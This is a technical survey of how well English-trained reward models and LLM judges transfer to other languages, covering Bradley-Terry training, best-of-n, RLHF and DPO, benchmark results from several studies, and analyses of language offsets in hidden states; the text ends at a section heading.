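# Using English-trained reward models to score and train language models in other languages

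## Reward models and what it means to use one across languages

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers people would judge better. Developers use reward models in the last stage of building a chat assistant, because a pretrained language model has learned only to continue text and will not dependably do what a user asks. They cannot pay people to grade every answer used in this training, so they collect a limited set of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use the model to score the rest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is the best-known account of this method. Labellers wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings for further training. People then preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter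 InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

Developers collect judgments mostly on English answers, but they also apply the resulting reward models to answers in languages such as Danish, Korean and Spanish. Since 2024, researchers have published a small number of papers on how well this works.

### How a reward model learns to score

Developers start from a base model, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. They replace the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's internal state into one number. Then they train it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. Researchers call the result a classifier reward model, although it outputs a score rather than a class.

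Labellers never write down a score in this process. They only pick the better of two answers, and the scores have to come out of those picks. The bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It sets the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$, given prompt $x$, equal to the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

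$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17, so training would make a larger correction to raise the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. At a difference of 3, the loss falls to about 0.05, and training on the pair barely changes the model.

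The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both does not change it. This training therefore does not ensure that a score of 1.2 means the same thing across prompts or languages. A reward model could score every Korean answer two points below its English translation and still order every Korean pair correctly. This is one reason researchers mostly test reward models one language at a time.

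Some datasets contain ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between two answers. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained their reward models for summarisation on yes-or-no quality ratings, with an ordinary classification loss, and kept the Bradley-Terry form for chat.

The other common kind of scorer is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, a test of reward models in 23 languages, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used a judging prompt that names the language of the question and the language the answers should be in. It tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, ignore the answers' length and order, explain its choice briefly, and finish with a verdict of A or B. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) instead has judges rate each answer from 1 to 5 against a written rubric,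 while its reward models get only the question and answer and return a continuous number. A developer can therefore change a judge's criteria by rewriting its prompt, but has to retrain a classifier reward model to change its criteria, because they come from its preference pairs and base model.

### What developers do with the scores

The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. Developers use reward scores to improve its output in three main ways.

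Best-of-n reranking does not change the policy. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This takes n times as much generation as producing a single answer. Wu and colleagues use the method in several analyses because it shows the reward model's effect without the complications of further training.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that the answers it tends to write score higher. Left unchecked, the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates, a failure known as over-optimisation. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage of training on example answers):

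$$r(x, y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.7 points for an answer that the policy has made 1,000 times more likely than it was at the start, so the change is worth making only if it raises the reward by more than that.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra. For any reward function, the policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty gives each answer its probability under the starting model, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, plus a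 term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both answers share the prompt. The loss is then the same as before, with the scaled log-ratio in place of the reward score, and a developer can minimise it directly on preference pairs.

Although DPO's training step doesn't use a reward model, much of the multilingual work on DPO uses one to build the preference data. For example, in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) had a policy write four answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the chosen and rejected answers for DPO.

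### Why English preferences end up scoring other languages

Plain text is plentiful in many languages, and developers can take example answers from existing datasets or generate them with a language model. Preference labels are harder to get. Wu and colleagues point out that these labels in principle require people who read the language to compare answers, and that developers should ideally collect new ones periodically, since a policy can over-optimise against an ageing reward model. OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-rated conversations in many languages, had enough data for Wu and colleagues' purposes only in English, Spanish and Russian.

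A developer who wants to improve a policy in Danish, for example, can pay for Danish labels or machine-translate English preference pairs, then train a Danish reward model on the result. The cheapest option is to use an existing English reward model to score Danish answers, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. The source language is the language of the preference data, here English, and the target language is the language of the answers, here Danish. A developer can use one reward model for any number of target languages this way.

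"English-trained" describes only a reward model's preference data. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to build preference pairs in six European languages besides English. Its preference data are only in English, but it is built on Qwen3-8B, a language model pretrained on many languages. Zhang and colleagues describe this combination as standard among openly available reward models. Such a model can have processed a lot of Danish text without being trained on any judgments of which of two Danish answers is better. Wu and colleagues expected transfer to work for roughly this reason. They reasoned that a good English answer should still be good when translated into Spanish, and that a multilingual base lets the reward model recognise it. They call the assumption weak, meaning easy to grant, but make an exception for tasks where quality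 depends on culture.

### Three different claims about transfer

A claim that a reward model "transfers" can mean any of three things, and each calls for a different comparison.

Pairwise accuracy is the usual measure of whether a reward model ranks answers in the target language as well as it ranks them in English. It is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score; guessing gives 50%. Ideally the pairs have the same content in both languages, so Gureja and colleagues machine-translated RewardBench, an English test set of 2,985 prompts with a better and a worse answer to each, and filtered out items that did not translate well. Every model they tested did worse on the translated pairs than on the English ones. On the translated benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured 88.2% for their Skywork model across 23 languages, against 83.5% for the LLM judge GPT-4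 Turbo. That is a good reason to choose the model, but its English score is also needed to tell how much accuracy it loses outside English.

An English-trained reward model can also be compared with a target-language reward model by having both score the same target-language pairs. Hong and colleagues did this with matched models, training one set on about 86,000 English preference pairs and another on machine translations of those pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. This keeps the underlying preferences the same, but it also means that their "Korean" reward model learned English preferences in translation. If an English-trained model beats it, a developer learns little about how either would compare with a model trained on Korean speakers' judgments.

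To test whether a policy improves when developers use these scores to select its answers or train it, a person or an LLM judge compares answers and the result is reported as a win rate. How to interpret the win rate depends on the opponent. Wu and colleagues compared each improved policy with the same policy before reward optimisation, so 50% means no change. They found that policies generally improved under a reward model trained in another language. Hong and colleagues measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, so the gain is the increase over the untuned policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

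A reward model can be much less accurate in a new language and still be useful there. For example, an English-trained reward model might pick the better answer 90% of the time in English and 72% of the time in Korean, while a reward model trained on Korean preferences manages 68% in Korean. The English-trained model is still the better choice for Korean, and reranking Korean answers with it would probably help, because 72% is well above the 50% expected from chance.

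The most doubtful assumption is that a more accurate reward model will produce a better policy. Gureja and colleagues list this among their limitations and cite earlier work in English where more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies. *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark designed around multilingual problems, tested the assumption with best-of-n selection. Five reward models each chose among 32 answers to competition mathematics questions in several languages. The models' results on RewardBench and its translated version had almost no correlation with how well they chose, while their results on MM-Eval correlated strongly, with an R² of 0.85. Five models and one mathematics test are weak evidence for preferring MM-Eval, which the same team built, but the failure of the other two benchmarks is a good reason not to infer policy gains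 from accuracy scores. Wu and colleagues reached a compatible result. They found that a reward model had to generalise on its original rating task for the policy to benefit, but how well it generalised did not fully explain how much the policy improved.

### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

All three answers may vary with the language. Researchers usually group languages by resource level, meaning how much text and labelled data exist for each, and they use two scales to do this.

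*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy et al., 2020) sorts languages into six classes by their number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and their number of Wikipedia pages, a measure of unlabelled text. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 4 languages, such as Korean and Russian, have comparable amounts of unlabelled text but fewer labelled datasets. Class 3 languages, such as Indonesian, have a strong web presence but a clear shortage of labelled data. Class 0 contains 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with virtually no data. *Aya Dataset* (2024), which documents a multilingual collection of instructions, merges the classes into higher-resource (4 and 5), mid-resource (3) and lower-resource (0 to 2). Many later papers use similar groupings.

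The other scale is based on a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has supplied much of the pretraining text for large language models. Common Crawl automatically detects the main language of each HTML page and reports the percentage of pages in each of 160 languages. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) calls a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium above 0.1%, low above 0.01% and extremely low below that. The version used here, from Son and colleagues, keeps the first two cut-offs and calls everything else low.

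The scales rate some widely spoken languages differently. In the table, the classes come from Joshi and colleagues, except Arabic's, which comes from the *Aya Dataset*. The shares come from Lai and colleagues' 2023 list.

| Language | Joshi class | Common Crawl share | Level by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 4.47% | High |
| Arabic | 5 | 0.67% | Medium |
| Vietnamese | 4 | 1.03% | High |
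| Korean | 4 | 0.65% | Medium |
| Indonesian | 3 | 0.80% | Medium |
| Bengali | 3 | 0.093% | Low |
| Swahili | 2 | 0.0077% | Low |

Even the class labels vary across papers. Gureja and colleagues, for example, list Arabic as class 3. The shares also change as the web changes. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the same cut-offs and classifies Indonesian as high-resource and Bengali as medium-resource, but it lists Bengali as low-resource when describing a safety test that follows an older grouping.

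For an English-trained reward model, the Common Crawl share is probably the more informative of the two scales, because the model's knowledge of the target language has to come from its base model's pretraining text. The share is a rough guide, since developers filter and rebalance web text before training on it. Neither scale measures how many preference pairs exist in a language.

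## English preference data compared with preference data in the target language

A developer who needs to score Korean answers can use an English-trained reward model or train a new one on Korean preference pairs. Hong and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled comparison, released in 2024 and published at the NAACL conference in April 2025. The English data gave better results, but it was compared only with machine translations of the same data. Several teams have since tested other kinds of multilingual data and mostly report small gains.

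### A matched experiment with translated pairs

Hong and colleagues pooled about 108,000 English preference pairs from five public datasets and kept 80% of them, about 86,000, for training. They used the translation model X-ALMA to translate these into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. For each language they trained two reward models, one based on Llama 3.2 and one on Qwen 2.5, both multilingual base models with 3 billion parameters.

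The test set was RewardBench, translated into the same four languages. Its four categories are chat, a harder chat set, safety, and reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. The overall score is the plain average of the four. The table gives pairwise accuracy, and its last four columns show how many points higher or lower the English-trained model scored in each category than the model trained on translated pairs.

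| Base model and test language | Translated data | English data | Gain | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | +4.3 | +7.2 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +6.9 |
| Llama, Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | +6.0 | +7.6 | +6.8 | +0.2 | +9.4 |
| Llama, Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | +4.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 |
| Llama, Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | +4.6 | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 |
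| Qwen, Spanish | 75.5 | 78.1 | +2.6 | +2.0 | −0.2 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| Qwen, Italian | 75.8 | 79.0 | +3.2 | +6.1 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +3.2 |
| Qwen, Korean | 68.5 | 72.8 | +4.3 | +2.3 | −1.6 | +4.5 | +12.2 |
| Qwen, Chinese | 69.4 | 72.2 | +2.8 | −11.1 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +16.9 |

English data did better on every average, but nearly three quarters of the total gain came from reasoning. Across the eight rows, it added an average of 11.7 points in reasoning, about 2 each in safety and hard chat, and nothing in ordinary chat.

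Chinese is the extreme case. The Llama model trained on Chinese pairs got 52.6% on Chinese reasoning, barely better than guessing, while the English-trained model got 79.3%. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained model was close to guessing at 54.7%, while the Chinese-trained model got 68.7%. Without the reasoning category, the Chinese-trained models would have scored higher than the English-trained ones, by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen. The better choice of training data for Chinese therefore depends on what a developer wants to score.

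Hong and colleagues link the reasoning gains to their finding that English training disturbed the base model's hidden states least. A simpler possible explanation is that translation can corrupt code and mathematical notation, in which case the models trained on translations would have learned from damaged examples. Another is a formatting cue in RewardBench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that in the benchmark's mathematics items, the better answer has its result in a LaTeX box, while the worse one has it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model that scores boxed answers higher can do well on these items without checking any mathematics, and that cue may survive better in English data than in translation. Nobody has tested either explanation on these models.

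The advantage of English data also shrank in a larger model. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues repeated the training with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The English-trained model was 0.9 points behind the Spanish-trained one in Spanish, but ahead of the model trained in the target language by 0.9 points in Italian, 0.6 in Korean and 1.1 in Chinese. In Chinese, the best of the five models was the one trained on Spanish translations, at 73.2% against 70.7% for the English-trained model, and the Chinese-trained model was the worst. On Chinese chat, however, the English-trained model still did worse than the Chinese-trained one, at 55.0% against 67.9%. Results from one larger base model don't establish that size is the reason for the smaller advantage, but they are reason to doubt that English data has a fixed lead of 3 or 4 points.

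### Ahead of the translated alternative, behind its own English score

The English-trained Llama model scored 71.6% on Korean pairs, 4.3 points higher than the model trained on Korean translations. It scored 90.0% on the original English pairs, about 18 points higher than on the Korean ones.

Much of the loss must come from something other than the language of the preferences, so Korean preference data probably wouldn't recover all of it. In Hong and colleagues' appendix, a Llama model trained on Korean preferences got 67.3% on Korean pairs and 79.6% on English ones, though it had seen no English preference data. All twelve of their target-language models, across four languages and three base models, did better in English than in the language of their own training pairs. The base models may understand Korean less well, or translation may have blurred the difference between the two answers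 in some test pairs. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every non-English test pair is a translation.

Reward models and judges from other groups lose accuracy in the same way. Hong and colleagues ran four of them on the same tests:

| Model | Type | English | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | Classifier reward model | 90.4 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 71.5 | 69.6 |
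| OffsetBias-8B | Classifier reward model | 89.4 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 86.7 | 80.4 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
| Self-Taught-Llama-70B | LLM judge | 90.0 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 74.1 |

ArmoRM is the best of the four scorers in English but the worst in Korean and Chinese, where it drops by almost 21 points. GPT-4o is the worst in English but beats ArmoRM in three of the other four languages. A developer who picks a scorer for Chinese by its English result can easily pick the wrong one.

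Hong and colleagues observe that their 3-billion-parameter models in the main experiment are on a par with ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM's developers trained it on more than 550,000 examples. The Llama version is within a point of ArmoRM in all five languages. But ArmoRM labelled 60,000 synthetic pairs in their pool of 108,000, so the small model learned largely from ArmoRM's choices, which makes the close match less surprising. Over half of the "English preferences" in this experiment are therefore the output of an English-trained reward model. The target-language models learned from the same labels attached to translated text, even where the translation had made the better answer worse.

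### Translated data against data written in the language

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, tested how much translating the training data degrades LLM judges. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an English training set that GPT-4 had generated for an earlier judge, Prometheus 2, then trained further versions with non-English data added. One version added machine translations of the English examples into French, Portuguese and Chinese. Another added the same amount of new material in those languages, 20,000 examples each, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written from scratch. A third version added Greek and Hindi to the new material.

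The evaluation covered both accuracy and whether each judge could improve another model's output. For each of 500 requests in French, Chinese and Hindi, the judge picked the best of 30 answers written by a small Qwen model. Improvement was measured by estimating how often the picked answer would beat the small model's ordinary one.

| Data added to the English set | MM-Eval | Translated RewardBench | English RewardBench | Best-of-30 win rate |
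|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 61.4 |
| Translated, 3 languages | 62.8 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 66.5 |
| Written in the language, 3 languages | 64.8 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| Written in the language, 5 languages | 66.2 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 66.1 |

On MM-Eval, where most items were originally written in the language being tested, translated data made the judge slightly worse than English data alone did. On translated RewardBench, the judge did as well with translated training data as with English data, and a little worse with freshly written data. It makes sense that a judge trained on translations would do relatively well on translated test items. The same effect should have helped Hong and colleagues' target-language models, which were trained and tested on translations, but they still did worse than the English-trained models.

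All three kinds of added data raised the win rate by 5 to 7 points but hardly changed accuracy. Pombal and colleagues conclude that data written in the target language is crucial for judges meant to improve multilingual output. "Crucial" is a strong word for a lead of 2.2 points over translated data, especially since adding Hindi, one of the three test languages, lowered the win rate again. The choice of base model affected accuracy much more than the added data did. With the same English training set, replacing Mistral 7B with Qwen 2.5 raised accuracy on translated RewardBench from 64.5% to 78.2%. The base model had less effect on the win rate, which was within 3 points across the four models they tried.

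Claude wrote the instructions, answers and feedback in the target-language data, and each answer's score was the one Claude had aimed for when writing it. No French or Hindi speaker judged which answer was better.

### More languages, or more data

Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, trained judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. These judges beat the team's earlier R3 judges, which were trained only on English data, on every multilingual test. With Qwen3-14B as the base model, they led by 1.1 points on translated RewardBench, 2.0 on MM-Eval and 1.5 on IndoPref, a set of Indonesian pairs with human labels. Anugraha and colleagues attribute the improvement to the multilingual data.

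But R3 had 4,000 or 14,000 training examples and mR3 had 100,000, so the comparison mixes language with quantity. Anugraha and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on smaller subsets of the multilingual data, which allows a fairer comparison. (Their table for this experiment has the MM-Eval and IndoPref columns swapped, and the figures below correct that.)

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | Translated RewardBench | English RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
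|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model as judge) | 84.5 | 88.0 | 80.1 | 68.8 |
| 14,000 English examples (R3) | 84.6 | 87.5 | 79.4 | 70.8 |
| 10,000 multilingual examples | 86.1 | 88.5 | 79.3 | 70.0 |
| 100,000 multilingual examples (mR3) | 87.6 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 72.2 |

With similar amounts of training data, a judge trained on multilingual data scored 1.4 points higher than one trained on English data on translated RewardBench, and about 1 point higher on the English original. On the two tests that aren't mainly translations, it scored the same or slightly worse. Multilingual data clearly beat English data only when there was ten times as much of it. The experiments didn't include a judge trained on 100,000 English examples, so it is unclear how much of those gains the same amount of English data would have produced.

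The 72 languages are also very unevenly represented. Languages in Joshi and colleagues' classes 0 to 2, which have the least data, contribute only 33 examples in total, while about 61% of the examples come from class 5, which includes English. Only 36% of the set consists of human preferences, taken from a public chatbot arena and HelpSteer3, and many of those are in English. Roughly half of the set is safety classification, and most of what remains is multiple-choice questions.

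### Preferences from fluent speakers

HelpSteer3, a dataset from NVIDIA, comes closer to supplying what Hong and colleagues' experiment lacks. It contains 40,476 comparisons by human annotators, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. Annotators for these had to be fluent in the language they judged. Three to five people compared each pair, with instructions to mark down answers in the wrong language. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the multilingual part and another on the roughly 32,000 English comparisons. Both models started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

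Wang and colleagues tested the English and multilingual reward models only in English. The multilingual model scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4% to 79.9%) and lower on JudgeBench (69.4% to 73.7%). The main difference is how the models treat length. When a concise good answer was paired with a concise bad one, the English model chose the good answer 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When the bad answer was longer, the English model fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model only to 78.3%.

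This result can't be attributed to the languages, because a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, who gave more hedged judgments, and the prompts came from an older and probably easier collection. Accuracy again predicted training results poorly. Reinforcement learning with the English reward model raised Llama 3.3's score on Arena-Hard, an English test of difficult requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual reward model raised it to 69.8.

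Anugraha and colleagues ran the missing multilingual test on two 49-billion-parameter judges that Wang and colleagues had trained on HelpSteer3 data, an English version and a multilingual version. The multilingual judge scored 89.0% on translated RewardBench, against 88.3% for the English judge, and was 0.8 points better on MM-Eval. It was also 0.9 points better on the English RewardBench, so the multilingual data helped no more in other languages than in English. On IndoPref, the only one of these tests based on people comparing answers in their own language, the multilingual judge was 1.2 points worse. This is weak evidence against native data, because Indonesian makes up 2.1% of HelpSteer3's multilingual part, or about 170 comparisons.

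None of these studies trains matched reward models, one on a large set of preferences in the target language and one on English preferences, and then tests both on new judgments from speakers of the target language. The data to do this now exist for French. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public site run by the French government where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data is in French. The votes are noisier than HelpSteer3's because they come from unpaid visitors, many of them probably in schools and universities. The licence also bars developers from training on answers from proprietary models, which make up 29 of the site's 104 models, and from some open models. It allows evaluation with those answers, so a French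 test set would be easier to build than a French training set.

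## Why scores learned in English carry over to other languages

An English-trained reward model picks the better of two Korean answers much more often than chance would, presumably because its base model produces similar internal states for English and Korean text with the same meaning. The formula for the score shows what has to be similar and what can differ.

### Content, language offset and remainder

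A classifier reward model runs the prompt and answer through the base model and takes the hidden state at the last position, which is a list of numbers $h$. An added layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the results to get the score, $r = w \cdot h$.

Suppose the same prompts and answers exist in several languages. The hidden state for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in language $\ell$ is then a sum of three parts:

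$$h_\ell(x, y) = c(x, y) + o_\ell + e_\ell(x, y)$$

The content part $c$ is the average state across all the language versions of that answer. The language offset $o_\ell$ is the average state in language $\ell$, taken over many answers, minus the overall average. The remainder $e_\ell$ is what is left, and it depends on both the answer and the language. The states for any set of parallel texts can be split this way, so the equation assumes nothing about the model. Zero-shot transfer, however, assumes that the remainder has little effect on the score.

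Two answers in the same language have the same offset, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$r_\ell(x, y_1) - r_\ell(x, y_2) = w \cdot \big(c(x, y_1) - c(x, y_2)\big) + w \cdot \big(e_\ell(x, y_1) - e_\ell(x, y_2)\big)$$

If the first answer is in language $a$ and the second in language $b$, the offsets stay in:

$$r_a(x, y_1) - r_b(x, y_2) = w \cdot \big(c(x, y_1) - c(x, y_2)\big) + w \cdot (o_a - o_b) + w \cdot \big(e_a(x, y_1) - e_b(x, y_2)\big)$$

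Here is an invented example in which the remainder is zero and the Korean offset lowers every score by 2 points:

| | Better answer | Worse answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Korean | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The better answer leads by the same margin in both languages, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it the same chance of winning in each. But the worse English answer scores 1.2 points higher than the better Korean one, so a system choosing from a mixed pool of English and Korean answers would favour the English ones just because they are in English.

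Unlike the offset, the remainder can change the order of answers within a language. If it lowers the better Korean answer's score by 0.5 and raises the worse one's by 0.4, the scores become 0.6 and 0.7, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher. In languages with smaller score gaps, a smaller remainder is enough to reverse the order.

English-only training does not constrain either term. Every pair in the loss has two English answers, so the offsets cancel there too. The weights can also learn to rely on features that separate good English answers from bad ones but have no Korean counterpart.

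### How large the offsets and remainders are

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* compares scores for the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. The offsets between languages are large and mostly run the opposite way from the example above. On average, the four reward models in the study scored English lowest, while Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were among the highest. When the prompt was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", a Skywork reward model in both English and Ukrainian correctly preferred the answer that challenged the premise to the one that accepted it. But it gave the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

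Pairwise accuracy can't reveal a difference like this because the offset cancels. The difference matters when a developer sets one cut-off score for all languages, for example to filter out harmful answers. Correcting each language's scores by a constant reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. The remaining differences were partly due to scores being more spread out in some languages than in others. After centring, 18.8% of the variation in scores came from particular answers scoring unusually high or low in particular languages, which is the remainder in the equation. Bad translations may explain some of this variation, since they make answers worse.

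The direction of the offset also depends on the model and the test. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a test on cultural common knowledge that kept each prompt in its original language and translated the answer into ten languages. Some reward models were much more consistent than others, and two of them favoured English.

Zhang and colleagues rely on the cancellation when they build preference pairs with an English-trained reward model. They argue that DPO depends on the relative difference between two answers, so the reward model only has to rank answers consistently within each language. Their policies mostly improved, which fits the argument, but they did not measure how well the reward model ranked answers in each language.

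### What English training does to the base model

The equation treats the hidden states as fixed, but developers usually update the whole base model during reward training, which can change all three parts. Hong and colleagues studied these changes to explain why their English-trained reward models did better than the ones trained on translations.

They took passages from Belebele, a reading test that exists in many languages, and ran each one through a reward model in English, Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Stacking the five final hidden states gives a matrix with five rows. Its singular values $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_5$ measure how much of the matrix lies along each of five perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. Hong and colleagues calculated the share of the largest:

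$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3 + \sigma_4 + \sigma_5}$$

A higher $f$ means that the model represents the five translations more alike. $f$ is 1 if the five states are identical and 0.2 if they are equally long and perpendicular to each other. For equally long states, a cosine similarity of 0.5 between every pair gives 0.38, and 0.9 gives 0.63.

The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the base model's value, while the Korean-trained ones moved furthest from it, towards more similar states. Both effects were stronger with Llama, which also lost more accuracy when trained on translated data. Korean-trained models were also among the least accurate. Averaged over the five test languages, the Korean-trained Qwen model scored 72.2%, compared with 77.8% for the English-trained one.

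Hong and colleagues conclude that reward training should preserve the base model's hidden states. To argue that these states are worth preserving, they examined token embeddings, the vectors a language model stores for each word or piece of a word. The lengths of these vectors partly reflect how much of each language was in the pretraining text. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were pretrained mainly on English, the lengths for English tokens were distributed differently from those for the other four languages, especially Korean and Chinese. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, the distributions were similar across languages. This is good evidence that Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 learned from plenty of text in each language, but it doesn't show that they give a Korean sentence and its English translation similar hidden states.

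The hidden-state results are correlations across ten reward models and have other possible explanations. Bad translations in the non-English training data could have both disturbed the hidden states and lowered accuracy, without one causing the other. English training may also change the base model less because the base model was pretrained on more English than any other language. To show that preserving the base model's hidden states causes better transfer, Hong and colleagues would have had to keep a Korean-trained model's states close to the base model's and check whether its accuracy rose.

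The measure rises when the model gives similar states to five texts with the same meaning, but it also rises when training pushes the states for all texts towards one direction, whatever the texts mean. A reward model only has to output one number, so it can lose a lot of detail and still do that. Lost detail may explain both why the Korean-trained models transferred badly and why their states became more alike.

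### Training the languages to look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (David Wu and Choudhury, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its method, DIAL, trains the base model to make the source and target languages harder to tell apart. It needs English preference pairs and unlabelled answers in the target language.

DIAL adds two small heads to the base model, the usual reward head and a critic. The critic gives each text a number and learns to make the average for English texts as far as possible above the average for Korean ones. A penalty limits how quickly the critic's output can change between nearby hidden states, so the difference can only be large if the English and Korean states are far apart. This difference approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. DIAL then updates the base model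 to shrink that distance, while also training it and the reward head on the English preferences.

Wu and Choudhury justify this with a bound on the error in the target language:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \le \epsilon_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong answer, $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the languages, and $K$ limits how quickly the score can change. The bound is only useful if answers that end up close together are also similar in quality. The distance compares the two sets of answers as wholes, regardless of which answers are good, so training could in principle line up good Korean answers with bad English ones and still bring the distance to zero. Wu and Choudhury list this kind of shortcut as a limitation.

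The DIAL experiments used questions from three Reddit forums, each with a preferred and a less preferred answer, machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The base model was Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. The table gives pairwise accuracy in the target language, averaged over the three forums and rounded.

| Training method | Korean | Thai | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
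| English pairs | 61 | 63 | 63 | 62 |
| English pairs, plus practice at writing the chosen English answers | 61 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| English pairs, plus next-word prediction on target-language text | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 |
| DIAL | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Translated pairs in the target language | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| English and translated pairs | 67 | 69 | 68 | 68 |

DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as training on translated preference pairs. All the scores are low, partly because Reddit users' preferences are noisy. The English-trained model also scored lower than the target-language models here, whereas in Hong and colleagues' main experiment the English-trained model scored higher. The two experiments used different data and base models, so the reason for the difference is hard to identify.

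The second row is a weak test of Hong and colleagues' advice, because continuing to train the model on writing does not directly penalise changes in the hidden states. This training should keep the base model closer to its original state, but it did not improve transfer.

The equation also implies that, to rank Korean answers better, DIAL had to change how the Korean hidden states were arranged relative to each other, so that good answers differed from bad ones in the same direction as in English. Shifting all the Korean states toward the English ones by the same amount would only change the offset, which cancels when the reward model compares two Korean answers. Wu and Choudhury's plots of the hidden states for Korean legal questions are consistent with this. With English-only training, good and bad English answers separated but the Korean ones stayed mixed together. With DIAL, good Korean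 answers grouped with good English ones.

This makes the two approaches easier to reconcile. A reward model can keep a large offset between languages without ranking answers any worse, but the difference between a good and a bad answer must point the same way in both languages. Training that erases detail can make the states look alike and still lose that direction, while DIAL is meant to align it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, since neither team ran the other's measurement on its own models.

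### What the 2026 work on shared representations adds

Three papers from 2026 test parts of this picture, though none of them uses reward models.

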